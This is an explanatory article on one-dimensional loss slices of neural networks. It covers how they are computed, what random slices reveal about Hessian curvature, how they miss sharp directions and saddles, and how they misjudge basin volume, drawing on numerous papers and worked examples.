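# One-dimensional loss slices of neural networks: how they are computed, what they measure and where they mislead

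## What is a one-dimensional loss slice, and how is it computed?

A one-dimensional loss slice is a graph of a neural network's loss along a straight line through its parameter space. To make one, a researcher shifts all the network's weights in small steps along one fixed direction, measures the loss at each step, and plots the results. Around a well-trained network, the graph usually looks like a valley. People study the steepness of its walls, and any bumps on them, to judge how sharply the loss rises near the network, how hard the training problem was, and how well the network will do on data outside its training set. The measurement takes only a few dozen lines of code, but whether it supports those judgements is harder to establish and depends a good deal on the details of the method.

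### The loss surface and its curvature

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into an output. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. Software stores the parameters in separate arrays, but one can join the arrays end to end into a single vector θ with n entries, as *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) does for its plots. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss L(θ), the model's average error over a set of examples.

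For classifiers and language models the loss is usually cross-entropy: the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, or to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Take two images:

- The model gives the correct class of the first image a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69.
- It gives the correct class of the second a probability of 0.1, for a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30.

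The cross-entropy over the pair is 1.50. A model that assigns equal probability to each of C classes has a cross-entropy of ln C, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. A loss above that value is worse than guessing. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Li and Zhan, 2024) shows the value as a dotted line across its slices.

If a network had two parameters, its loss L would be a surface of hills and valleys over a flat map. The gradient at a point is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one per parameter. It points in the direction of steepest rise, and gradient descent steps the opposite way. For a network with n parameters θ₁, …, θₙ, the Hessian H is the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives, with ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ in row i and column j, and it describes how the surface bends. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches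 without turning. Its eigenvalue is the curvature of the surface along that direction, which is positive where the surface bends upward and negative where it bends downward. The top eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The trace of H is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) defines the mean curvature as the trace divided by n.

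For example, the loss L(x, y) = 5x² + 0.5y² has its minimum at the origin. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so the eigenvalues are 10 and 1, the trace is 11 and the mean curvature is 5.5. At a distance α from the minimum, the loss is 5α² along x and 0.5α² along y. Both curves are correct slices through the same minimum, but the slice along x is ten times as steep.

The Hessian of a real network is too large to write out. For a model of 7.6 billion parameters it would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, and *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes forming it as infeasible even for models with millions of parameters. The paper instead multiplies the Hessian by vectors. Each product takes about as much compute as one backpropagation, the pass that computes the gradient, and repeated products give the top eigenvalue and an estimate of the trace. This method is harder to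 use on large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) notes that the solvers can need hundreds of these products and that fast attention code often doesn't support second derivatives, which is why most studies of this kind have stayed near 10 million parameters. A slice can be computed from loss values alone, without any Hessian-vector products.

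A plot can show a function only along a line or as a surface over two directions, so a function of millions of variables has to be viewed through slices, as *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) explains. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) adds that the number of possible slices is enormous, because both the directions and the centre point can vary. It shows nine combinations of directions for each of its two loss functions.

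### Definition and origin

Given parameters θ and a direction d, a vector with the same n entries, the loss slice is

f(α) = L(θ + αd),

where α is a number that the researcher sweeps through a range. At α = 0 the network is unchanged. A slice between two sets of parameters, θ_A and θ_B, has the same form. People often write the points on it as (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, which is θ_A + αd with d = θ_B − θ_A, so α = 0 is the first network, α = 1 the second and α = 0.5 the halfway point.

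Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) introduced the technique in this second form, along the line from a network's initial parameters to its trained ones, in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*. When a learning curve, the usual plot of loss against training time, goes up and down, one can't tell whether the loss surface is bumpy or the optimiser keeps changing direction because each step uses only a small, noisy sample of the data. Evaluating the loss at fixed points on a line separates the measurement from the optimiser's step-to-step movements. They computed the loss over the whole training set at 200 values of α between 0 and 1, plus 200 more in the first hundredth of the line and 200 in the last hundredth. Li, Xu and colleagues later made random directions a standard tool for comparing networks, adding a step called filter normalisation, which scales each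 part of the direction to the corresponding part of the network.

### The procedure

1. Store a copy of θ.
2. Draw or choose d. For a random direction, draw one independent standard normal number for each weight.
3. Scale d: to length 1, to the length of θ, filter by filter, or not at all.
4. Pick a grid of α values, evenly spaced and symmetric about zero. Li, Li and Zhan use 41 points from −1 to 1.
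5. For each α, load θ + αd into the network, switch off dropout and compute the average loss on a fixed set of examples.
6. Reload the stored copy. Subtracting αd again is not quite the same thing, because rounding errors build up.
7. Repeat with other directions, and plot the curves together or as a mean with a band around it.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to small language models. It uses 100 Gaussian directions per checkpoint (a copy of the parameters saved during training) and the same 1,000 validation examples each time, with a shared random seed.

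The symmetric grid matters because a network is rarely exactly at a minimum, so the loss curve still has some slope at α = 0. Averaging f(α) and f(−α) cancels the effect of that slope and keeps the effect of curvature. Shivagunde and colleagues do this when they reduce each set of curves to one sharpness score, the average rise in loss over all directions, distances and both signs.

Dropout is a training method that sets a random selection of a network's internal signals to zero on each pass. If it is left on, the loss at a single α changes each time it is computed. To avoid this, Goodfellow and colleagues trained separate networks without dropout for their finest grids, where the noise would have appeared as false structure.

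### Choosing the direction

| Direction d | How to get it | What researchers use it to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw every entry from a standard normal distribution | How does the loss respond to a typical disturbance of the weights? |
| Between two checkpoints | Subtract one parameter vector from the other | Does the loss rise on the way from one to the other? |
| Gradient or optimiser update | Take the step that training would take next | How large a step can training take before the loss goes up? |
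| Hessian eigenvector | Compute it from Hessian-vector products | How sharp is the sharpest direction, and does the surface bend downward anywhere? |
| Singular vectors of the weights | Decompose each weight matrix and keep one component | How much does the loss depend on the strongest component of each matrix? |

The checkpoint row covers several uses. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, say that the start-to-finish version is common and that earlier work had used it to draw conclusions about how difficult the optimisation was. Shivagunde and colleagues run lines between successive checkpoints of one training run, and also between models trained by different methods. For the second use, they first convert every model to ordinary dense matrices, because two of the methods store weights in a factored or sparse form. They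 leave out a third method because it has a nonlinear step between its factors and so has no dense equivalent.

Any matrix is a sum of components, each the product of a column vector, a row vector and a positive number called the singular value, which gives the component's strength. For the singular-vector row, Shivagunde and colleagues build d from the k-th strongest component of every weight matrix, at its full strength, and call the result a PCA direction. With k = 1, moving to α = 0.1 makes each matrix's strongest component 10% stronger, and moving to α = −1 removes it.

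Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, add the worst-case direction, which is the d of a given length that damages the model most. No formula gives this direction, so they search for it with an optimiser. They plot benchmark scores, while most studies plot cross-entropy.

### Units on the horizontal axis

The scale of α depends on how d is scaled. If d is a unit direction, with length 1, α is the Euclidean distance moved. If d is a Gaussian direction, with independent standard normal entries, α is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight. Two papers can therefore plot the same slice with α values that differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

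To convert, one needs the length of a Gaussian direction. The square of each entry averages 1, so the n squares add up to about n and the length is close to √n. For large n "close" is an understatement. Böttcher and Wheeler give a bound on the probability that the average squared entry differs from 1 by ε or more: at most 2exp(−nε²/4). With n = 7.6 billion and ε = 0.001, that is about 2e⁻¹⁹⁰⁰. So

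distance = noise per weight × √n.

Chen and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model that has 7.61 billion parameters according to *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026). Multiplying the noise per weight by the square root of the parameter count, about 87,200, gives the Euclidean distance the model moves. Noise of only 0.0015 per weight therefore moves it 0.0015 × 87,200 ≈ 131. For noise of 0.003, the formula gives 262. Chen and colleagues report a slightly smaller distance, 250.99, because their figure corresponds to a round 7.0 billion parameters.

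To put the distance of 131 in context, Chen and colleagues measured how far various kinds of further training move the same model. One run on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with model answers, moved it 3.14. The developers' own fine-tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M, lies 152 away, and the separately trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B lies 1,821 away. Random noise of the same lengths would have a standard deviation per weight of about 0.00004, 0.0017 and 0.02. These figures compare only length, and a fine-tuning step and a random step of equal length can have very different effects on the loss. To plot such directions on one axis, Chen and colleagues rescale the fine-tuning and worst-case directions to the length of a Gaussian one.

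The choice of units also changes any curvature read off the plot, and a sharpness figure means very little without its units. A second derivative scales with the square of the step, so the same curve has n times the curvature on the Gaussian axis that it has on the unit axis. For this model, that is a factor of 7.6 billion.

### Settings that change the curve

A slice can be computed on training data or held-out data. Both are legitimate, but they can rank networks differently. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares image classifiers trained with two methods that aim for flat minima. RWP adds random noise to the weights during training, while sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains against a damaging shift of the weights. On the training data, an RWP network sat in a flatter minimum than every SAM network in the comparison, but on the test data two of the SAM networks were flatter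 than it was. A slice on training data describes the surface that the optimiser worked on, while a slice on held-out data is closer to what a user of the network would care about. Li, Xu and colleagues draw both on the same plot in their comparison of small-batch and large-batch training, which seems safest.

The number of examples used to compute the loss varies between papers. Goodfellow and colleagues used the full training set, Shivagunde and colleagues used 1,000 examples, and some papers use a single batch. Using the same examples at every α limits the effect of a small sample on the curve's shape. Suppose the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.5. An average over 1,000 examples then has a standard error of about 0.016. If the examples are fixed, most of that error shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Drawing new examples at each α instead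 adds noise that differs from point to point, and 0.016 is more than twice the sharpness scores of 0.005 to 0.007 that Shivagunde and colleagues report for one method along its strongest singular direction. A fixed sample avoids this noise but can still be unrepresentative.

Too narrow a range of α shows only a flat line or a plain parabola, and too wide a range squeezes the region of interest into a few pixels. Li, Xu and colleagues had to plot their unscaled slices twice, once from −1 to 1 and once from −0.2 to 0.2. The spacing between points also matters. Li, Li and Zhan found that the surface around one deep image network looked chaotic at their usual range and smooth again when they widened the range fourfold. They kept the same number of points, so the gaps also grew fourfold, and the grid probably stepped over the fluctuations.

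Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts each signal's mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances, which it uses in place of the batch's own in evaluation mode. Anyone plotting a slice therefore has two separate decisions to make.

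The first decision is whether to move the learned scales and shifts along d, like any other parameters. Li, Xu and colleagues keep them fixed in their two-dimensional random plots. The second is how to handle the running averages. These describe the signals inside the original network and no longer fit once the weights have moved, so part of any rise in loss may come from outdated averages. Li, Li and Zhan recompute them by running the data through each shifted network once before measuring the loss. They also tried leaving the averages unchanged, and the curves along random directions still had a single valley. On a line between two trained networks, Li, Xu and colleagues interpolate the running averages along with the weights. Most current language models normalise each token's signals separately and keep no running averages, so the second decision does not arise for them.

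### Cost

Computing slices takes one pass over the evaluation examples for each α value in each direction. These are forward passes, which compute the network's outputs but no gradients, and each takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step on the same data. Five directions at 41 points each need 205 passes, or 201 if one measures the shared centre only once. Recomputing batch-normalisation averages at every point about doubles the work. A two-dimensional surface at the same resolution needs 1,681 passes for a single pair of directions, which is a large part of the appeal of one-dimensional slices.

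Averaging over many directions greatly increases the computation. With 100 directions, and assuming ten steps on each side of zero, each checkpoint requires 2,001 loss evaluations. On 1,000 examples, that is about two million forward passes of a single example. This is manageable for the models Shivagunde and colleagues study, which have up to 350 million parameters and each fit on one graphics processor, but much less manageable for a model twenty times the size.

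Kalra and colleagues need only five or six forward passes because they search for a single point on the curve instead of tracing all of it. They move along the optimiser's next update to find the step size at which the loss climbs back above its starting value. They double or halve the step until they have that point between two bounds, then bisect until the bounds agree to within about 6%. This shortcut let them follow curvature through the training of a model with 7 billion parameters.

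## What does the curve along a random direction measure?

Near α = 0, the curvature of a slice along a random direction is an estimate of the loss surface's mean curvature, which is the average of all n eigenvalues of the Hessian. In a large network, this estimate usually changes little from one random direction to the next. It contains almost no information about the few sharpest directions, whose curvature can be many thousands of times larger than the mean.

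### The expansion and its averages

For small α, the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss gives

f(α) ≈ L(θ) + α(g·d) + ½α²(dᵀHd),

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian at θ. The slice has slope g·d at its centre and curvature dᵀHd.

Let d be a random unit direction. Its n squared entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/n. The product of two different entries averages zero, because it is as likely to be negative as positive. The slope along d, g·d, therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of |g|/√n. In a network with a million parameters, the slope along a random direction is typically about a thousandth of the slope along the gradient.

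For the curvature, it helps to write d in terms of the Hessian's unit eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ:

dᵀHd = λ₁(d·u₁)² + … + λₙ(d·uₙ)².

The squares are weights that add up to 1, so the curvature of any slice is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. For a random direction each weight averages 1/n, and the curvature averages tr(H)/n. A longer calculation with fourth powers gives its standard deviation, about √2·‖H‖_F/n. Here ‖H‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. (The approximation assumes that the eigenvalues vary by much more than their mean, as they do in trained networks.)

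Along a Gaussian direction, the curvature averages tr(H), which is n times the average for a random unit direction, and has a standard deviation of √2·‖H‖_F. For small α, the sharpness score of Shivagunde and colleagues is therefore a multiple of the trace.

Random slices look alike because every random direction has a small component along each eigenvector of the Hessian H, and the millions of small contributions to the curvature add up to nearly the same total each time. The standard deviation of this curvature relative to its mean is √2·‖H‖_F/tr(H), which is small when many eigenvalues of the same sign contribute to the trace. The ratio is large when positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel, and the curvature then differs between random slices, even in sign.

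The loss can have very sharp directions even when the curvatures of random slices agree closely. Suppose the slices of a million-parameter network have a mean curvature of 0.002, with a standard deviation of only 0.1% of that mean. By the formula above, the Hessian could still have an eigenvalue of 1.4, which is 700 times the mean. This eigenvalue would have little effect on the slices because a random direction almost never has a sizeable component along that one eigenvector.

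### A worked example

A network with a million parameters might be at a minimum of the loss where ten eigenvalues of the Hessian are 100 and the other 999,990 are 0.001. The trace is then 1,000 + 999.99 ≈ 2,000, so the mean curvature is 0.002. The ten sharp directions contribute about half of that, and all the others together contribute the rest.

The Frobenius norm is about 316, so the standard deviation of the curvature across random slices is 0.00045. About 90% of random slices have a curvature between 0.0014 and 0.0028, and on a plot they would look like nearly the same shallow bowl. The chance that a random direction has a curvature of at least 1, a hundredth of the top eigenvalue, is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

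| | Typical random direction | Sharpest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.002 | 100 |
| Rise in loss at distance 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| Distance at which the loss has risen by 0.1 | 10 | 0.045 |
| Step limit for gradient descent, 2/λ | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The last row matters most in practice. On a quadratic surface, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. If η is above 2/λ, that factor is below −1, so the parameters overshoot the minimum by more at each step. A learning rate of 1 would multiply the distance along each of the ten sharp directions by −99 at every step, though it might seem very cautious to someone who judged the surface by a random slice.

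The top eigenvalue also limits the step size η in real training. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (Ma, Kunin et al., 2022) describes the edge of stability, a pattern in which the top eigenvalue tends to climb to about 2/η and then stay near it when gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair et al., 2026) reports that a 150-million-parameter language model was at such an edge when trained with large batches. With small and medium batches, gradient noise limited the step size instead.

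### Saddles that look like minima

A saddle point is a point of zero slope where the surface bends upward in some directions and downward in others. Changing ten of the small eigenvalues to −50 turns the example into a saddle point. The trace falls to about 1,500 and the mean curvature to 0.0015, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. Only about 1 in 2,800 random slices would curve downward, yet moving a distance of 0.1 along one of the ten changed directions lowers the loss by 0.25.

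Böttcher and Wheeler worked out the general case for two-dimensional plots with Gaussian directions. Averaged over all random choices of directions, the plot's Hessian has tr(H) in both diagonal positions and zero elsewhere. The average plot therefore bends by the same amount in every direction, so it cannot show a saddle. The point looks like a minimum if the trace is positive, a maximum if it is negative, and a flat region if it is near zero.

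They then simulated functions with exactly known Hessians, whose eigenvalues were all 1 or −1 except for a single zero. For each function they drew 10,000 random pairs of directions and checked whether the resulting surface curved upward in one direction and downward in another.

| Directions curving upward | Directions curving downward | Trace | Random surfaces that showed a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
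| 500 | 500 | 0 | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | about 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | none |

In the middle row, 44% of the directions are downward, yet 199 out of 200 random plots don't show them. In the top row, the result depends on when the averaging is done. Averaging the plots' Hessians before computing curvatures makes the saddle look flat, while computing the curvatures first and then averaging them gives one positive and one negative value. A one-dimensional slice has only one curvature at its centre, so it can't show both signs there. In the balanced case, it would look like a minimum half the time and a maximum the other half.

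The same thing happens with real networks. Böttcher and Wheeler studied two image classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The smallest and largest eigenvalues are −16.4 and 5,007.9 for ResNet-56, which has 855,770 parameters, and −109.1 and 1,937.5 for DenseNet-121, which has 6,956,298. Both networks are therefore at saddles. Plots along the matching eigenvectors showed this clearly, but along random directions both networks appeared to be at a minimum.

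This hidden negative curvature probably doesn't matter much for these two networks. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, and ResNet-56 already has a training loss of 0.00092. If the curvature stayed at −16.4, the loss would reach zero within a distance of 0.011, so the downward bend has to flatten out before then. For DenseNet-121, with a loss of 0.00081, the distance is 0.004. The random plots showed the wrong type of point, but neither network could have lowered its training loss by more than 0.001. The same error could matter more for a model with a loss of 2 or 3, which has far more room to decrease.

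Li and colleagues also looked for hidden negative curvature. At each point of their two-dimensional plots, they computed the smallest and largest eigenvalues and mapped the absolute value of the ratio of the smallest to the largest. Regions that looked convex (bending upward everywhere) had only small negative eigenvalues. For DenseNet, these were under 1% of the size of the positive ones over a large region. That is hard to reconcile with Böttcher and Wheeler's figures for DenseNet-121, which give 5.6% at the centre. For ResNet-56, though, the ratio is only 0.3%.

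### Is the plotted curvature an average of the true ones?

For interpreting random plots, Li and colleagues had also given the rule that a plot's principal curvatures are weighted averages of those of the full surface, where the weights are chi-square random variables (sums of squared standard normal draws). Principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and a two-dimensional plot has two.

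Böttcher and Wheeler reject the claim that the plot's principal curvatures are weighted averages of the eigenvalues of H. In their account, the entries of the plot's small Hessian are weighted sums of the entries of H, but computing the principal curvatures from those entries requires a further formula that includes a square root.

A one-dimensional slice has a single curvature, equal to the weighted sum derived above. With a Gaussian direction, each weight is the square of a standard normal number, a chi-square variable. The weights add up to about n instead of 1, so one has to divide the sum by n to get a true average.

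In two dimensions, the correction is right about the weights but worded too strongly. Each principal curvature of the plot is the curvature along one line in the plotted plane, so it is still a sum of the eigenvalues with non-negative weights. But that line is the one along which the plot bends most, or least, so it depends on H, and the weights are no longer simple chi-square draws.

The practical part of the rule holds in both cases. A weighted sum of eigenvalues with no negative weights can be negative only if some eigenvalue is negative. A downward bend anywhere on an accurately computed slice therefore proves that the full surface has negative curvature in some direction at that point. An upward bend proves only that the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in that sum. Scaling the direction filter by filter changes the weights but never makes them negative, so the same argument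 applies.

### Estimating the trace from slices

The average curvature along random Gaussian directions estimates the trace of the Hessian, which can be useful in itself. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted a parabola to the loss at 50 evenly spaced points from α = −0.05 to 0.05 along each direction, then averaged the fitted curvatures. They compared the result with Hutchinson's method, which estimates the trace by averaging zᵀHz over many random vectors z, where H is the Hessian. Using the same random vectors, both methods approached the true traces of 0 and 600 at similar rates, but a close estimate took a thousand or more directions.

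The slice version works with software that can't compute second derivatives, but its 50 forward passes take more computation than one Hessian-vector product. Böttcher and Wheeler warn that it may also be less accurate, because the user has to choose a range of α in which the loss is close to a parabola. The range they use doesn't carry over from one problem to another. In the test functions, which have 1,001 variables, α = 0.05 along a Gaussian direction is a distance of 1.6, while in ResNet-56 it would be a distance of 46.

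### What real Hessians look like

Measured spectra have the same general shape as the example's, with a handful of large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work as finding this shape, and adds that the eigenvalues of well-trained image networks and language models follow a power law. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) proposes an explanation based on symmetry. In this account, a slightly different architecture or data distribution would give a highly symmetric set-up in which many eigenvalues must be zero or exactly equal. The real network breaks that symmetry, which splits those groups of eigenvalues into the observed clusters and outliers.

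The most detailed measurements of Hessian eigenvalues for a language model come from Meterez and colleagues, who used a model they trained on 3 billion tokens. They used the Lanczos method, which starts from a vector v, applies the Hessian repeatedly, and returns a small set of representative eigenvalues with weights. Each eigenvalue has weight (v·uᵢ)², as in a slice along v. A slice gives only the weighted mean of the eigenvalues, but with 1,200 Hessian-vector products they could resolve eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest.

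Runs with small and medium batches had a distinct group of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the last layer, which computes a score for each token. Beyond this group, the i-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as a power of i, with an exponent of about −0.65 for the Hessian and −0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix, a part of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues.

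Those exponents give a rough check on the worked example. If all the eigenvalues of the 168-million-parameter model followed such a law, the largest would be about 78,000 times the mean with the first exponent and 5.8 million times with the second. The real spectrum is less regular, but the example's ratio of 50,000 looks modest.

The pattern is more extreme in larger models, though the measurements are much cruder. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, ran ten Lanczos steps on a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model that DeepSeek had trained further. On text from Wikipedia, nearly all the spectral weight was at one value close to zero. The other nine values ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000. Their combined weight was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, equivalent to some 50 directions out of 70 billion, so they would have almost no effect on a random slice.

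With ten steps, one random starting vector and only a sample of the data, the individual eigenvalues are rough estimates, and the large negative ones also need careful interpretation. When Granziol tested Pythia, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, on its training text, the negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample grew, but they remained on other text. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) again found very large negative eigenvalues when they tested OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text, but they didn't know what data OpenAI had used for training. Whether a language model sits at a saddle may therefore depend on which text is used to compute the loss.

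Since the sharpest curvature and the mean curvature can differ so much, it makes sense to measure them separately. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) estimates both the top eigenvalue and the mean curvature for language models of 124 to 163 million parameters. It also estimates the range of the loss along a random direction, out to a point where each weight array has moved by half its own length. At that distance, the range doesn't necessarily follow the mean curvature.

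### Where the quadratic picture ends

All these results describe a parabola, but a loss slice is approximately a parabola only near its centre. As α grows, the third and fourth derivatives also affect its shape. Averaging f(α) and f(−α) removes the third-order term but leaves the fourth.

Granziol and Juarev point out that estimating the curvature from three points on a slice along a unit direction, as (f(ε) − 2f(0) + f(−ε))/ε², gives exactly a weighted average of the true curvature along the line from −ε to ε. The weights are highest at the centre and fall linearly to zero at the ends. When ε is large, the estimate is therefore a correct average over a stretch of the line, but it may be quite different from the curvature at the model itself.

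A made-up slice shows the size of the effect. Let

f(α) = 0.1(1 − e^(−50α²)) + 0.005α²,

a narrow dip about a tenth of a unit wide inside a broad shallow bowl. The curvature at the centre is 10.01. Three points with ε = 0.01 give 9.99, while three points with ε = 1 give 0.21. A plot from −1 to 1 with only a few points would miss the dip's shape altogether.

Ma and colleagues observed this kind of structure in real networks. They plotted the loss along the gradient and along a random direction, around points on the training path of VGG11, an 11-layer image classifier. In both directions, they found a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. They also looked on a finer scale at the gradient direction in three image networks trained by gradient descent until the loss stopped falling. The loss grew more slowly than a parabola, because its curvature was highest near the minimum and declined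 on both sides. They conclude that the quadratic approximation holds only in a very small region around the minimum.

This slower growth also makes the step limit from the worked example less strict. On a true parabola, gradient descent diverges when the learning rate is above 2/λ. If the surface flattens farther from the minimum, an overshoot moves the parameters to where the same learning rate is stable. Ma and colleagues proved that, for a one-dimensional function of this shape, the parameters end up jumping back and forth between two points on either side of the minimum from almost any starting point. Oscillation then starts at the limit, and training can continue without diverging at learning rates well above it.

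Rounding error limits how far α can be shrunk to make the parabola fit. In the worked example, moving 0.01 along a random unit direction raises the loss by 0.0000001, which is about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic for a loss near 1. If the average direction is flatter, it takes a larger step to produce a measurable rise, so the measurement averages over a longer stretch of the line. Granziol and Juarev found a related trade-off when they approximated Hessian-vector products by differences between gradients. For a language model of 160 million parameters, the spectrum had clear outliers with steps from 0.0001 to 0.001, but looked like that of a random matrix at 0.00001 and at 0.01.

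Meterez and colleagues, however, found that a quadratic model can stay accurate for surprisingly long. At ten checkpoints in a training run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, continued training on the approximation, and compared the outcome with the original run. With a batch size of 64, the approximation made at the halfway point failed almost at once, but the one made 90% of the way through predicted the fall in loss to within 10% over a further 8.4% of the training budget.

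That doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, because Meterez and colleagues ran a different test. They followed the path that training takes, with a learning rate that shrinks towards the end, and their approximation uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out negative curvature. Neither result establishes how far from the model the parabola holds along random slices through some other network. One can find that distance by computing 2[½f(α) + ½f(−α) − f(0)]/α² at several values of α. While the parabola holds, the results agree up to rounding error. Once they differ by more than that, the slice's curvature reflects a wider region and no longer represents the mean curvature at the model.

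## How much of the surrounding region do a few slices cover?

A few dozen random slices are enough to establish how roughly 90% of directions behave. They give very little information about how large the low-loss region around the network is, or whether a better network lies somewhere else, because both depend on directions too rare for random sampling to find.

### The share of directions

Suppose a share p of all directions has some property, for example that the loss has risen by less than 0.1 at a distance of 10. If a researcher draws k independent random directions, the chance that all of them have the property is pᵏ. For p = 0.9 and k = 44, this is 0.0097, and it is smaller for any lower p. A researcher who finds the property in all 44 directions can therefore say with 99% confidence that at least 90% of all directions have it.

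| Random directions tried, all with the property | Share of all directions with it, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | at least 39% |
| 10 | at least 63% |
| 44 | at least 90% |
| 100 | at least 95% |
| 459 | at least 99% |
| 4,603 | at least 99.9% |

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the calculation, so 44 directions are as good for a model with 100 parameters as for one with 70 billion. The bound requires the researcher to fix the property and the number of directions before looking at the curves, and it covers only the kind of direction drawn, around that one network. A single failure raises the number of directions needed for the 90% claim from 44 to 64. The general version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, takes the number of successes and the number of draws and gives the lowest share compatible with them at the chosen confidence.

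Chen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound to argue that Qwen2.5-7B sits in a basin, a region in which a chosen measure of performance stays nearly constant. They report in the main text, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions preserve performance at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. That level is hard to reconcile with their appendices, where the model's safety score is constant only up to 0.001, its coding score has dropped to zero by 0.006, and the basin's size is given as 0.003. The noise levels listed for the test also stop at 0.003. The test's permitted error probability is 0.01 too, so they may have confused the two numbers in the main text. I would rely on the claim only up to 0.003, and for the safety score only up to 0.001.

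The same appendix gives a sample size of 100,000 directions. If all of them had passed, the bound would be 99.995%, so the 90% claim allows for nearly one in ten of them to have failed. Even a bound of 99.995% would allow some terrible directions. In the previous section's worked example, even moderately sharp directions were far too rare for any feasible sample to contain one.

### Why volume is different

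The size of the low-loss region is a separate matter from the share of directions. For each unit direction u, let r(u) be the distance at which the loss first passes some threshold. The region inside those distances has the volume

V = Cₙ × (average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions),

where Cₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The power n makes this average extremely sensitive to the longest radii. With a million parameters, a 1% longer radius multiplies rⁿ by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁹⁹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴³²¹. If only one direction in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ had a radius 1% longer than the rest, those few directions would contain nearly all of the volume.

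The worked example had ten eigenvalues of 100 and 999,990 eigenvalues of 0.001. On such a quadratic surface, the region where the loss has risen by less than 0.1 is an ellipsoid. It extends 0.045 from the centre along each of the ten sharp eigenvectors and 14.1 along each of the others, while its radius along a typical random direction is 10. Treating the region as a ball of radius 10 would underestimate its volume by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. The missing volume lies along directions with almost no component along any of the ten sharp eigenvectors, and 99% of it lies along roughly one in 6 × 10²¹ of all directions.

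Scherlis and Belrose (2025) derive the general rule behind this gap in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. The squared radius along a random direction is usually close to the harmonic mean of the ellipsoid's squared half-axes, but the volume depends on their geometric mean, which is at least as large. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the short axes, which lie along the sharp directions.

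Sampled radii can therefore mislead even when they are used only to compare two networks. If the ten sharp eigenvalues in the example fell to 0.001 like the others, the typical radius would rise from 10 to 14.1, and the estimated volume would grow by a factor of 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, while the true volume would grow by a factor of only 10²⁵. The essay *Hessian and Basin volume* raises this objection to the method. With so few samples, the estimate behaves like the trace of the Hessian, whereas the volume depends on the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues. A volume estimated from a handful of random slices may thus measure little more than the mean curvature.

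### Correcting the volume estimate

In 2020, Huang and colleagues used radii of this kind to compare the basins of image networks, defining a basin as the points near a minimum where the loss is below a cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose build on that method. They find each radius by binary search along a random direction, but they measure the change in the network's outputs instead of its loss. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The usual cutoff is an average divergence of 0.01 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

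To reach the longer radii, they sample unevenly:

1. Draw a random unit vector u.
2. Multiply it by a matrix P that stretches the flatter directions and shrinks the sharper ones. P has determinant 1, so it leaves volumes unchanged.
3. Measure the radius r along the resulting vector v = Pu.
4. Use (r/|v|)ⁿ in the average, where dividing by |v|ⁿ compensates for the uneven sampling.

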